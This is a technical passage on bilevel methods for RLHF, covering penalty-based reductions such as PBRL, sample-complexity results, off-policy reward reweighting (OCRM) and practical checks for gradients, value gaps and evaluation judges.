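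Wu and colleagues, who extended SAIL to rankings, build a similar defence for longer lists. Their adversary may replace the observed ranking with any other with probability ρ:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) · (loss on the observed ranking) + ρ · (highest loss on any ranking)

A list of K responses has K! possible rankings, but the one with the highest loss puts the responses in ascending order of implied reward, so sorting is enough to find it. With two responses, the method adds a penalty only when the label agrees with the policy's ranking, since a label that disagrees is already the worst case.

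For fixed lists and log-linear policies, this robust loss is convex, and Wu and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² samples bring it within ε of its minimum. When the policy generates the lists, the loss is no longer convex, and the same rate guarantees only an approximately stationary point. They report that in language-model experiments, the correction largely preserved performance with clean labels and improved it with corrupted ones. They also report that it made longer lists more reliable in online training, where a reward model supplied the rankings.

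## Replacing the lower level with a penalty

SAIL removes the inner training loop by treating every policy as the optimum of the reward it implies. A different reduction keeps the reward model and the policy as separate variables. It drops the requirement that the policy be optimal for the reward and adds a cost for falling short:

minimise over φ and θ: f(φ,θ) + λ · p(φ,θ)

Here f is the leader's loss, such as the log-loss on pairs of responses from π_θ. The penalty p is zero when π_θ is the best response to r_φ and positive otherwise, and the weight λ sets how heavily π_θ is penalized for falling short of the best response. Both φ and θ are now variables of one problem, so an engineer can take gradient steps in both.

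Penalties of this kind have long been used for two-level problems, but their convergence proofs assume a uniform PL condition at the lower level, which nobody has established for reinforcement learning. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, adapt the approach to problems where the follower is a reinforcement learner. They describe their algorithm as the first for this class of problems that provably converges using only first derivatives.

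### The value penalty

The most direct penalty is the value gap, the difference between the best attainable objective under the current reward and what the current policy achieves:

p(φ,θ) = max over π: J(π,φ) − J(π_θ,φ)

With KL regularisation, this gap has a simple form. As the derivation of the optimal policy π_r showed, the policy's objective for one prompt is

J(π,φ) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π_r )

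The maximum of J is β log Z, so subtracting J(π,φ) from it leaves

value gap = β · KL( π ‖ π_r )

The value gap of the reference policy is V(r), the possible gain that SELM rewards. The penalty pulls the policy and the best response π_r towards each other, since changing the reward also changes π_r.

### The Bellman penalty

Shen and colleagues also propose a penalty for tasks with several steps. Let Q*(s,a) be the highest achievable total when the follower starts in state s with action a and behaves optimally afterwards. The Bellman penalty is the loss from letting the current policy choose only the first action:

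p(φ,π) = E_s[ max over π': ( E_π'[Q*] − β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref) ) − ( E_π[Q*] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) ]

The starting states s come from a fixed distribution that gives every state positive probability. By the same algebra as before, this penalty equals β times the average over s of KL( π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ), where π* is the optimal policy. The value gap over many steps is also β times a sum of these divergences, but the sum is over the states that the current policy visits, with later steps discounted.

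This difference makes the Bellman penalty easier to analyse. Its weights on the states are fixed, so it is strongly convex in the policy's probabilities. The value gap's weights change with the policy, so it may not be convex. When a whole response is treated as one action, as in most of the RLHF formulations so far, there is only one step and the two penalties are identical.

### How large the penalty weight must be

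With a finite λ, the policy generally falls a little short of the best response, because a small shortfall costs little and can lower the leader's loss. A short argument bounds the shortfall. Suppose f varies by at most C over all allowed rewards and policies. Replacing the policy with the best response to the same reward would remove the whole penalty and raise f by at most C. If the current solution is nevertheless optimal, λ times its value gap cannot exceed C. To keep the value gap below δ, it is therefore enough to choose

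λ ≥ C/δ

The solution also has the lowest f of any reward-policy pair whose value gap is no larger than its own. If another pair with an equal or smaller gap had a lower f, it would also have a lower penalised objective. So the solution exactly solves a relaxed version of the original problem, in which the follower may fall short of its optimal value by up to δ.

For the Bellman penalty, Shen and colleagues prove that a much smaller weight is enough:

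λ ≥ L / √(βδ)

L bounds how fast f changes with the policy's probabilities. Reducing δ by a factor of 100 now requires increasing λ by a factor of only 10, instead of 100. The proof requires β > 0 because the KL term provides the strong convexity. In the one-step case, this better rate also holds for the value penalty.

Gradient methods may find only local solutions. Shen and colleagues show that these also solve the relaxed problem locally, as long as the policy is a table of probabilities and λ is of order 1/δ. The proof uses gradient dominance, which means that a policy with no promising direction of improvement must already be close to optimal. The constant in this condition should be (1−γ) · min ρ(s), where ρ is the starting distribution, but the 2024 paper prints its reciprocal. An example with two equally common one-step tasks and no regularisation disproves the printed version, and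 the paper's later lemma on two-player games gives the constant correctly. The correction matters because long tasks and rare starting states make the constant small and the required λ large.

### The penalty in the running example

Let q be the probability that the policy answers A, and let p_A = σ(r_A − r_B) be the probability that the reward implies. With β = 1 and a 50/50 reference policy, p_A is also the best response. The penalised objective, averaged over all pairs as in the earlier calculations, is

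[q² + (1−q)²] · ln 2 + 2q(1−q) · [ −0.8 ln p_A − 0.2 ln(1−p_A) ] + λ · KL( q ‖ p_A )

Setting the derivative with respect to the reward gap to zero gives

p_A = ( λq + 2q(1−q) · 0.8 ) / ( λ + 2q(1−q) )

so the reward settles on a weighted average of what the policy does and what annotators prefer. Solving this together with the condition for q gives the table, which is an original calculation. The condition number in the last column is the largest curvature of the objective at the solution divided by the smallest.

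| λ | Policy's probability of A | Probability implied by the reward | Value gap | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.2% | 76.6% | 0.066 | 2 |
| 1 | 70.1% | 73.0% | 0.0021 | 7 |
| 10 | 72.0% | 72.3% | 0.000024 | 66 |
| 100 | 72.15% | 72.18% | 0.0000002 | 650 |

For λ ≥ 1, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks roughly as 1/λ and the value gap as 1/λ². The general bound λ ≥ C/δ is very conservative here. If the reward gap can range from −3 to 3, f stays between 0 and about 1.6, so the bound requires a λ of up to 1,600 to guarantee a value gap of 0.001, when a λ of about 1.5 is enough.

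As λ grows, both columns approach 72.2%, the biased optimum of the two-level log-loss. A weaker penalty leaves the reward closer to the annotators' 80%, which it matches exactly in the limit of λ = 0. In that limit, the policy answers A half the time because that produces the most mixed pairs, but a new policy trained on the same reward could reach 80%. Averaging only over pairs of distinct responses again removes the bias in this example, and any positive λ then gives 80% for both.

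### The gradient of the penalty

The gradient in the policy parameters is easy to obtain. The maximum value does not depend on θ, so ∇_θ p is just the ordinary policy gradient with its sign reversed. The gradient in the reward parameters has to account for the maximum, because changing the reward changes the best response as well as its score. But at the best response, a small change of policy has no first-order effect on J, so only the direct effect of the reward on the score remains:

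∇_φ p = E[ ∇_φ r_φ(x,y*) ] − E[ ∇_φ r_φ(x,y) ], with y* from π_r and y from π_θ

Computing this gradient requires neither a Hessian nor a derivative of the best response, which are the parts of the hypergradient that are slow to compute. A descent step lowers the reward of responses that the best-response policy gives more often than the current policy does, and raises the reward of those it gives less often. In the running example, the gradient with respect to the reward gap is p_A − q.

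The first expectation still requires responses from π_r. Since the engineer cannot compute π_r directly, she trains a second policy on the current reward and samples from it. The Bellman penalty has the same requirement because both of its expectations follow the best response after the first action. They differ only in which policy chooses that action.

Pairs of responses come from π_θ, so f also depends on θ. The gradient of f in θ is the sampling term, which now enters the policy's update directly instead of passing through the best response.

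### The algorithm

Shen and colleagues call their method PBRL, for penalty-based bilevel reinforcement learning. With the value penalty, one round of its RLHF version works as follows:

1. Start from the current reward model r_φ and policy π_θ, with fixed λ and step size α.
2. Train a second policy π̂ on r_φ until it is close to the best response.
3. Sample pairs of responses from π_θ, have annotators label them, and estimate the gradient of the log-loss in φ (the direct term) and in θ (the sampling term).
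4. Sample further responses from π̂ and π_θ. Subtract the average reward gradient under π_θ from the average under π̂ to estimate ∇_φ p, and use minus the policy gradient for ∇_θ p.
5. Move φ and θ by −α times the gradient of f plus λ times the gradient of p. If either leaves its allowed set, replace it with the nearest point inside.
6. Return to step 2 with the updated pair.

Step 2 still contains an inner loop. Shen and colleagues assume this loop uses policy mirror descent, which needs only about log(λ²/ε) iterations to make π̂ accurate enough. They prove that, if f and p are smooth, the average squared gradient of the penalised objective falls below ε after about λ/ε rounds. The bound allows for some error in π̂.

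The count of λ/ε holds only if the starting policy is close enough to the best response. The bound is proportional to the starting value of the penalised objective, which includes λ times the initial value gap, and dividing by a step size of order 1/λ multiplies this term by λ again. Starting from a policy far from the best response would therefore give a bound of about λ²/ε. In RLHF, one can avoid this by starting with the reference policy and a reward model that scores all responses equally, since the initial value gap is then zero.

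### The price of a large penalty weight

The convergence proof requires a step size of at most 1/(L_f + λL_p), where L_f and L_p bound the curvature of the loss and the penalty. Increasing λ tenfold therefore requires steps about ten times smaller.

The running example shows why this slows training. The penalty rises steeply when the reward and the policy disagree, with curvature proportional to λ. When they move together, the penalty stays near zero and only the log-loss determines the slope, so the curvature in that direction does not grow. As λ increases, the objective looks like a narrow valley with steeper walls and an equally flat floor. A step short enough to avoid bouncing between the walls makes little progress along the floor.

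Near the solution, reducing the remaining distance by 99% takes about 30 steps at λ = 1, 300 at λ = 10 and 3,000 at λ = 100. These counts assume exact gradients and a step size of one over the largest curvature.

Sampling noise is a second problem. The reward update multiplies λ by the difference between two averages, and that difference shrinks as 1/λ. In the example with λ = 1, it takes about 470 responses from each policy to reduce the standard error to the size of the difference. At λ = 10 it takes about 41,000, and at λ = 100 about 4 million. The responses don't need human labels, because the calculation uses only the reward model's gradient, but they still take compute.

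### Experiments with PBRL

Shen and colleagues tested the RLHF version on the Atari games Seaquest, BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man. They compared PBRL with the alternating method of Christiano and colleagues and with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the true game score. A script, not people, compared clips of 25 time steps and labelled the one with the higher true score as preferred. Training began with 576 labelled pairs, and each later pass of reward learning added 16 new ones. A buffer kept the latest 3,000 pairs.

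| Game | Labelled pairs for each preference method | PBRL against alternating RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 2,100 | Similar final score, steadier training |
| BeamRider | 9,000 | Higher score |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,900 | Higher score |

On BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, PBRL also became comparable to A2C with the true score. Shen and colleagues plot learning curves but do not tabulate the scores or state how many training runs each curve represents, so the size and reliability of the advantage are unclear.

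The experiment differs from the algorithm in the theorem. The description of the Atari set-up mentions one policy network and no second policy for the best response. In the policy update, the coefficient on the leader's loss started at 0.001 and decayed during training. If the policy's own reward has weight 1, this corresponds to a λ that starts at 1,000 and grows. Shen and colleagues found training "very sensitive to this coefficient" and chose it so that the leader's loss converged stably. Alternating RLHF has no such coefficient, so this tuning may have favoured PBRL.

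A smaller experiment compared the two penalties with a baseline on ten random Stackelberg games, in which the leader and the follower both have policies. Each game had 100 states and five actions per player. In the baseline, each player followed the gradient of its own return and ignored the other's reaction. Both penalties gave the leader a higher return than the baseline and brought the follower's value gap close to zero. The value penalty gave the highest return. The weights were only 2 for the value penalty and 7 for the Bellman penalty. With the value penalty, one policy-gradient step per round was enough to update π̂. This suggests that small problems need smaller weights and fewer inner-loop steps than the proofs require, much as in the running example.

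The longer version by Shen and colleagues extends the method to followers who play a zero-sum game with each other. The lower-level solution must then be an equilibrium, so the penalty is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other's strategy stays fixed. This sum, the Nikaido-Isoda function, is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In five random games with ten states, a designer who adjusted the players' rewards earned more with this penalty (λ = 4) than with an earlier meta-gradient method.

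### How many samples the method needs

Shen and colleagues count rounds but not samples. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) count samples in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, and their result also covers continuous states and actions. Their algorithm uses the same value penalty but updates the reward more slowly. For each reward, it trains one policy to maximise J and another to maximise J minus 1/λ times the leader's loss. The second policy minimises the penalised objective for that reward, which leaves only the reward to optimise.

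This nesting avoids the narrow valley in the reward update. In the running example, once the policy has converged for each reward, the curvature in the reward gap stays near 0.12 however large λ is. The difficulty moves to the inner training runs, which must be accurate enough for λ times the difference between their results to be useful.

Gaur and colleagues need about 1/ε³ samples, which a rough count can reproduce. Using a finite λ biases the gradient by an amount of order 1/λ, so keeping the squared bias below ε requires λ² of about 1/ε. Sampling noise has variance of order λ² divided by the number of samples, so keeping the variance below ε takes about 1/ε² samples per reward update. With about 1/ε updates, the total is about 1/ε³. The analysis assumes that the policy's penalised objective satisfies the PL condition for every sufficiently large λ.

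The printed algorithm has a sign error in the reward update. It subtracts the penalty's gradient from the gradient of the leader's loss, although the formula a page earlier adds it. With a large λ in the running example, the printed version would settle at 91% A instead of 72%, because it reverses the sampling term. The mistake may be only a typo, since the derivation uses the correct sign.

### A single loop

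*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Sihan Zeng and colleagues, removes the inner loop as well. It keeps the same two policies as Gaur and colleagues but updates them at the same time as the reward model. Each policy (the actor) has its own running estimate of future reward (the critic). In every iteration, each policy takes one action, and the algorithm uses the two resulting samples to update both critics, both policies and the reward model.

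The reward's step size shrinks faster than the policies', which gives the policies time to catch up with each change in the reward without an inner loop. λ grows slowly. In the version with fixed regularisation, it is proportional to the sixth root of the number of iterations, so a tenfold increase in λ takes a million times as many iterations. Starting with a small λ allows large early steps, and its later growth removes the bias. The engineer does not have to choose a target accuracy in advance, because the guarantee keeps improving with further training.

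With fixed regularisation, the algorithm needs about 1/ε³ samples, the same rate as the nested method. Zeng and colleagues also gradually reduce the regularisation so that the algorithm approaches a solution of the problem without an entropy bonus, which takes about 1/ε¹⁰ samples. The fixed-regularisation result is usually the relevant one for RLHF, since engineers want to keep the KL penalty.

Like AHO's analysis, the proofs assume that J has an invertible Hessian, here for every setting of the policy's parameters. The softmax policies in the analysis cannot satisfy this, because adding the same number to the logit of every action in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Fixing one logit at zero would remove this redundancy, but in the running example at the true reward gap, the second derivative of J still passes through zero when the policy answers A about 93% of the time. The algorithm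 never computes a Hessian, so it may still work well, but the guarantee needs a weaker assumption.

### Positive tweets

Zeng and colleagues also used their algorithm to train a language model to write tweets with positive sentiment. Both the language model and the reward model were small four-layer transformers. A rule-based sentiment analyser replaced annotators. It scored each text from −1 to 1, and the higher-scoring text in each pair was labelled as preferred.

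The penalty method reached a better sentiment score than the two main baselines, "Partial SGD" and standard RLHF. Partial SGD alternated between updating the reward model and the policy after every pair, without accounting for how each update affected the other. Standard RLHF fitted a reward model to a large batch of samples from the initial language model and then froze it. Zeng and colleagues attribute the penalty method's better score to the baselines' failure to fully handle the coupling between reward learning and policy training.

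Partial SGD is a more informative baseline than standard RLHF because, like the penalty method, it collects fresh comparisons from the changing policy. Stale data is therefore less likely to explain why it does worse. But the penalty method also trains two policies and has extra step sizes and weights to choose. The paper shows the result as a curve, without a table of final scores.

The experiment set the regularisation weight to zero, so nothing kept the policy close to its starting point. It reported only sentiment, and a model could score highly on that by repeating one cheerful phrase. Applying the result to ordinary RLHF would first require testing whether the tweets remained varied and readable.

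### Supervised fine-tuning at the lower level

The follower can be something other than a reinforcement learner. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) puts supervised fine-tuning at the lower level, which fits the policy to example answers, and DPO at the upper level, which uses people's comparisons.

A penalty plays a different role if both levels train the same policy. In the earlier example, 90% of demonstrations but only 80% of comparisons favour A. Only one policy fits the demonstrations best, so an exact two-level solution would answer A 90% of the time and the comparisons would have no effect. The upper level can influence the result only where several policies fit the demonstrations equally well, for instance on prompts the demonstrations do not cover.

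With a finite penalty weight, both sources matter:

minimise over θ: L_DPO(θ) + λ · ( L_SFT(θ) − lowest possible L_SFT )

L_SFT is the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. With β = 1 and a 50/50 reference policy, the best probability of A is (0.8 + 0.9λ)/(1 + λ), which is 85% at λ = 1 and 89% at λ = 10. Apart from a constant, this objective has the same form as RPO's, which adds a fine-tuning loss to DPO. In the reward-learning problem, a larger λ brings the penalised solution closer to the solution of the engineer's original problem. Here, raising λ indefinitely would discard the comparisons, so she would have to choose it by how much she trusts each kind of data.

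## Choosing a reduction and checking the result

Choosing between these methods mostly means weighing memory and tuning effort against the value of keeping a reward model. The last row of the table gives the largest language model used with each method in the experiments described so far. For plain alternation, it instead gives the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.

| | Hypergradient | Reparameterisation (SAIL) | Penalty | Plain alternation |
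|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in memory | Policy, reference policy, reward model | Policy, reference policy | Two policies, reference policy, reward model; the single-loop version adds two critics | Policy, reference policy, reward model; PPO adds a critic |
| Inner solves | A near-optimal policy for each reward update | None | A near-optimal policy for each reward update; none in the single-loop version | None that must reach a set accuracy |
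| Extra hyperparameters | Policy steps per reward update | None in the exact form; mixture weight and gradient coefficient in practice | Penalty weight and its schedule, ratio of step sizes | Policy updates between refits |
| Main assumptions | A best response that changes smoothly with the reward, through a KL penalty or an invertible Hessian | Loss uses only reward differences; β and the reference policy stay fixed; the policy can be optimal for any reward | Smooth losses; no poor stationary points for the follower | Reward model fits preferences wherever the policy goes |
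| Reusable reward model | Yes | Only the one the policy implies | Yes | Yes |
| Largest language model | 1B, with an approximate steering term | 8B | A small four-layer transformer | 405B |

### What the differences mean in practice

Reparameterisation is the natural choice when memory is limited. Full training with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision takes about 16 bytes per trained parameter, while a frozen parameter takes 2. If every model has 8 billion parameters, SAIL needs roughly 144 GB for one trained and one frozen model. A penalty method that trains two policies and a reward model needs about 400 GB. Low-rank adapters, which Ding and colleagues used, narrow the gap because several policies can share one frozen base model. Online DPO needs no more memory than SAIL, so limited memory is not a reason to include the sampling term.

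A penalty method suits an engineer who will need the reward model later, perhaps to rank candidate answers or train the next policy. A SAIL policy also implies a reward, but scoring a response with it requires running both the policy and the reference policy.

Penalty methods can also handle some preferences that do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. SAIL can replace the logistic curve with another, but it needs extra parameters to use numerical ratings or comparisons between answers to different prompts. A penalty method keeps the reward explicit, so it can use both kinds of data. If preferences are circular, no reward can represent them, and the game between two policies is a better fit.

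The closed-form hypergradient is easiest to justify when added to an existing RLHF pipeline. The pipeline already trains a policy on each reward model and samples from that policy, so computing the sampling term takes one more weighted backward pass through the reward model. The method needs no penalty weight, but its formula is correct only when the policy is close to optimal for the current reward.

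Plain alternation is still a sensible default when the reward model is large and fresh labels are plentiful. In the running example, it reaches the annotators' 80%, while the exact two-level log-loss gives 72%.

Published convergence rates are a poor basis for choosing a reduction. Wu and colleagues list a sample complexity of about 1/ε³ for both PARL and SAIL, but they take that rate from Gaur and colleagues' analysis of a different algorithm. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* lists no sample complexity for PARL because PARL's analysis counts only iterations.

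### Does the correction beat alternation on equally fresh data?

A fair test compares two training runs that differ only in whether the gradient includes the sampling term. Both should start from the same checkpoint, use the same prompts, annotators and number of labels, and have their learning rates tuned with equal effort.

Runs with and without the sampling term can share responses for only one update, because after that their policies differ and generate different responses. An engineer can therefore do two experiments. In the first, she takes a checkpoint from the middle of an online DPO run, samples and labels one batch, and computes the update with and without the sampling term. She then scales both updates to the same length and compares the resulting policies. The checkpoint has to be some distance from the reference policy, because the sampling term averages zero at the reference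 policy. In the second experiment, she trains both versions to the end on their own responses, because the sampling term's effect includes any change it causes in the data.

A third run would help rule out noise as the source of the gain. The sampling term adds noise to the gradient, which can by itself change how a policy explores. Shuffling the values of F_θ between pairs from different prompts keeps the noise similar but makes the term average zero. If the shuffled version does as well as the unshuffled one, the gain did not come from correcting for the coupling.

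In the running example, the correction would fail this test because the policy scores about 0.90 on the true KL-regularised objective with the sampling term and 0.916 without it. The correction is more likely to pass when the reward model cannot fit the preferences, so the comparison should include reward models of several sizes.

Among language-model experiments, the one by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to this design, although its leader is the policy and its correction approximates the steering term. The corrected model won 54.6% of decided comparisons against ordinary iterative RLHF without oracle preferences in the selection step. Each method generated its own candidates in an otherwise identical pipeline, and each had only one training run.

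Ding and colleagues separately varied the share of fresh data and the coefficient of the added gradient. Their results for DPR are the most relevant because its only added gradient is the sampling term. They plot this sweep but don't tabulate it, and the sign error in their appendix code may have affected the results.

Wu and colleagues later compared SAIL with DPO, but their comparison cannot settle the question because their printed algorithm leaves out the sampling term and their DPO baseline is not a matched online run. In games and simulated robotics, SoBiRL and PBRL mostly beat alternating RLHF, but those comparisons changed more than one gradient term.

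None of these experiments shows that the sampling term improves a language model when both methods have equally fresh data. The best evidence for any such correction is the small gain from the steering term.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Collecting new comparisons in every round is expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose reusing the old ones with different weights. Their method, OCRM, multiplies the loss on each stored pair by

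w = [ π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x) ] / [ π_ref(y_w|x) · π_ref(y_l|x) ]

where π is the current policy and π_ref is the policy that wrote the pair. A pair that the current policy would write more often counts for more. This is importance weighting, a standard correction for training data that come from a different distribution than the one of interest.

In the running example, when the policy has moved from 50% to 80% A, a pair of As has a weight of 2.56, a mixed pair 0.64 and a pair of Bs 0.16. The weighted shares are then 64%, 32% and 4%, the same as the current policy would produce.

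With unlimited data and exact importance weights, refitting on reweighted old comparisons is equivalent to refitting on fresh ones. OCRM holds the weights fixed while it fits the reward model, so it searches for the same stable point as alternating RLHF and has no sampling term. It keeps the data up to date without collecting new comparisons, and it could be combined with a two-level correction.

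Long responses make exact weights unusable. If the current policy gives every token a probability 10% higher than before, a pair of 50-token responses has a weight of about 14,000. A few such pairs would dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues bound the error of the weighted reward model by a quantity proportional to the largest possible weight. With their 278,496 training pairs and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone exceeds the largest possible loss once the largest possible weight passes about 194.

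OCRM therefore flattens the weights by raising them to the power 0.001 in its main language-model experiments. A pair has to become about 10⁴⁶ times less likely before its weight falls by a tenth, so the weights stay close to equal. OCRM also resets the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy each time it refits the reward model, on the reasoning that the new reward model should be most accurate there.

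The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses. The tasks are summarisation and short chatbot replies, and the models come from two open families, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. The Pythia 6.9B runs used GRPO, a variant of PPO without a critic.

| Task and model | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, one refit | OCRM, two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
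| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM with two refits beat both baselines in every row. Only the first row is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points for PPO and OCRM. The same 8-billion-parameter reward model was used both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. In a separate test on summaries, GPT-4.1 Nano was used for both, and the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with OCRM after two refits.

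An ablation on Pythia 1B suggests that most of the gain comes from moving the KL reference. PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. These figures come from a single seed, and none of the runs refitted the reward model with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting. Making the weights less equal did not clearly help. With one refit, raising the exponent to 0.03 to do this gave a win rate of 72.2%, compared with 74.3% at 0.001.

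Moving the reference also weakens the KL penalty, so Ackermann and colleagues tried PPO with a range of smaller penalties. The best of these beat default PPO but not OCRM. The strongest support for the weighting itself comes from a two-dimensional toy problem, where they used exact weights and a reward network with four hidden units. On this problem, PPO stalled, while OCRM came close to the optimum in three rounds.

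Weighted preference optimisation (Zhou et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to DPO, multiplying the loss on each pair by the current policy's probabilities for the two responses. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this weight matches the correct ratio only if the original policy was uniform. Weighted preference optimisation still beat DPO by 1 to 3 points in three of the four summarisation tests, but it lost in both chatbot tests.

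### What developers use

The developer pipelines these papers describe use forms of alternation. Ackermann and colleagues describe Llama 3's post-training as several rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Gauthier and colleagues cite work on InstructGPT, Anthropic's early assistant, Llama 2 and Gemini as examples of retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses.

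These examples date from 2022 to 2024, so they do not show whether a developer has since adopted a two-level correction. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, uses a method close to part of OCRM. It resets the KL reference during long training runs, and Ackermann and colleagues call this identical to their run with only the reference moved.

Developers can describe training as "online" or "iterative" without claiming to use a two-level method. Evidence of a two-level method would be a gradient term for the effect of sampling or reward retraining, or a penalty on the value gap.

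### Checking the gradient and the value gap

The check that takes the least compute is done before any language-model training. On a problem with only a few possible responses, the engineer can compute the objective exactly, change one parameter slightly, and compare the resulting slope with the gradient from her code. She has to recompute the probability of every pair after the change, because the sampling term accounts for how those probabilities change with the parameter.

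In the running example at 80% A, raising the log-odds of A by 0.1 gives a SAIL loss of 0.6354, and lowering them by 0.1 gives 0.6280, so the slope is 0.037. If the code returns a gradient of zero, the sampling term is missing, which is an easy mistake to make because automatic differentiation treats sampled responses as constants. If the gradient is negative, the code has a sign error. The test has to use a point other than the reference policy, because code without the sampling term would pass there.

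The version that samples pairs should agree with the exact one. With the optional constant ln 2 added to F_θ, about 320 sampled pairs reduce the standard error to a tenth of the slope. After the gradient passes, the engineer can check a whole training run the same way. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* does this on a 10-by-10 grid, where the leader places a goal and the follower learns to walk to it. The grid is small enough to compute the leader's true objective after every update.

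During training, the value gap measures how far the policy is from optimal for the current reward. If the reward gap in the running example is ln 4 but the policy answers A only 70% of the time, the value gap is 0.028. For a language model, the engineer can freeze the reward, train a copy of the policy for longer and record how much the KL-regularised objective improves. Apart from sampling error, that improvement is a lower bound on the value gap.

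If the gap grows from one reward update to the next, the reward is changing faster than the policy can adapt. Hypergradient formulas are then unreliable, and a penalty method no longer solves a problem close to the original one. More policy steps or smaller reward steps should reduce the gap. If Z is estimated from a small sample, the estimated gap may be negative. The true gap cannot be, so a negative estimate means that the sample missed the rare responses that contribute most to Z.

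This check does not apply to SAIL, because every policy has a value gap of zero under the reward that the policy implies. For the other methods, a small gap shows only that the policy is close to optimal for the reward, which may be wrong.

### Checking the reward and the responses

To test the reward model, the engineer samples new pairs of responses from the current policy, has annotators label them, and measures how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher. With 400 new pairs, the standard error of this accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points. If accuracy stays high on the original test pairs but falls towards 50% on the new ones, the policy has moved outside the range where the reward model is reliable. Ackermann and colleagues saw this drop in their toy problem, where the true reward rose at first and then fell.

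Checking only accuracy would miss the distortion caused by the two-level log-loss. In the running example, a reward model that predicts a 72% preference for A picks the same winners as one that predicts 80%. Comparing predicted with observed preference rates reveals the difference, which is four standard errors for 400 mixed pairs. The engineer should make this comparison separately for easy and hard pairs, because the policy can improve the overall average by changing how often each kind appears.

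Measuring response diversity requires several answers to each prompt, sampled at the temperature used in training. Ackermann and colleagues evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.01, which suits measuring typical quality but hides most of the variety. The clearest sign of failure is a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time. In the running example, replacing the KL reference with the latest policy reduces the share of mixed pairs from 32% to 11%, and doing so again reduces it to 3%.

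In the earlier three-response example, the two-level loss removed the second-best answer and kept the worst one, which a count of distinct answers can miss. An engineer can detect this by checking whether the quality of the worst few answers to each prompt falls while the average rises.

The final evaluation should use a judge that had no part in training. Ding and colleagues report both scores from the reward model that labelled DPR's training pairs and win rates judged by GPT-4, and the two measures rank different variants first.

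| Model and method | Score from the training reward model | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, DPP | 2,090 | 46.7% |
| Phi-3, DPR | 2,495 | 42.3% |
| Llama-3, DPP | 2,051 | 50.4% |
| Llama-3, DPR | 2,587 | 47.2% |

DPR has the higher reward score but the lower win rate on both models. A large lead on the training reward that shrinks or reverses under another judge suggests that the policy has learned quirks specific to that reward model. GPT-4 is not a fully independent judge, since it also produced UltraFeedback's ratings, and Ding and colleagues gave it the prompt template used to create the dataset. It is better to use a judge from a different model family than the preference oracle, as Gauthier and colleagues did.

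Detecting a small gain also takes many comparisons. An engineer needs about 1,200 comparisons without ties for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54% at the usual 5% significance level. She also needs to train each method several times, because more comparisons cannot show whether a single run was lucky.
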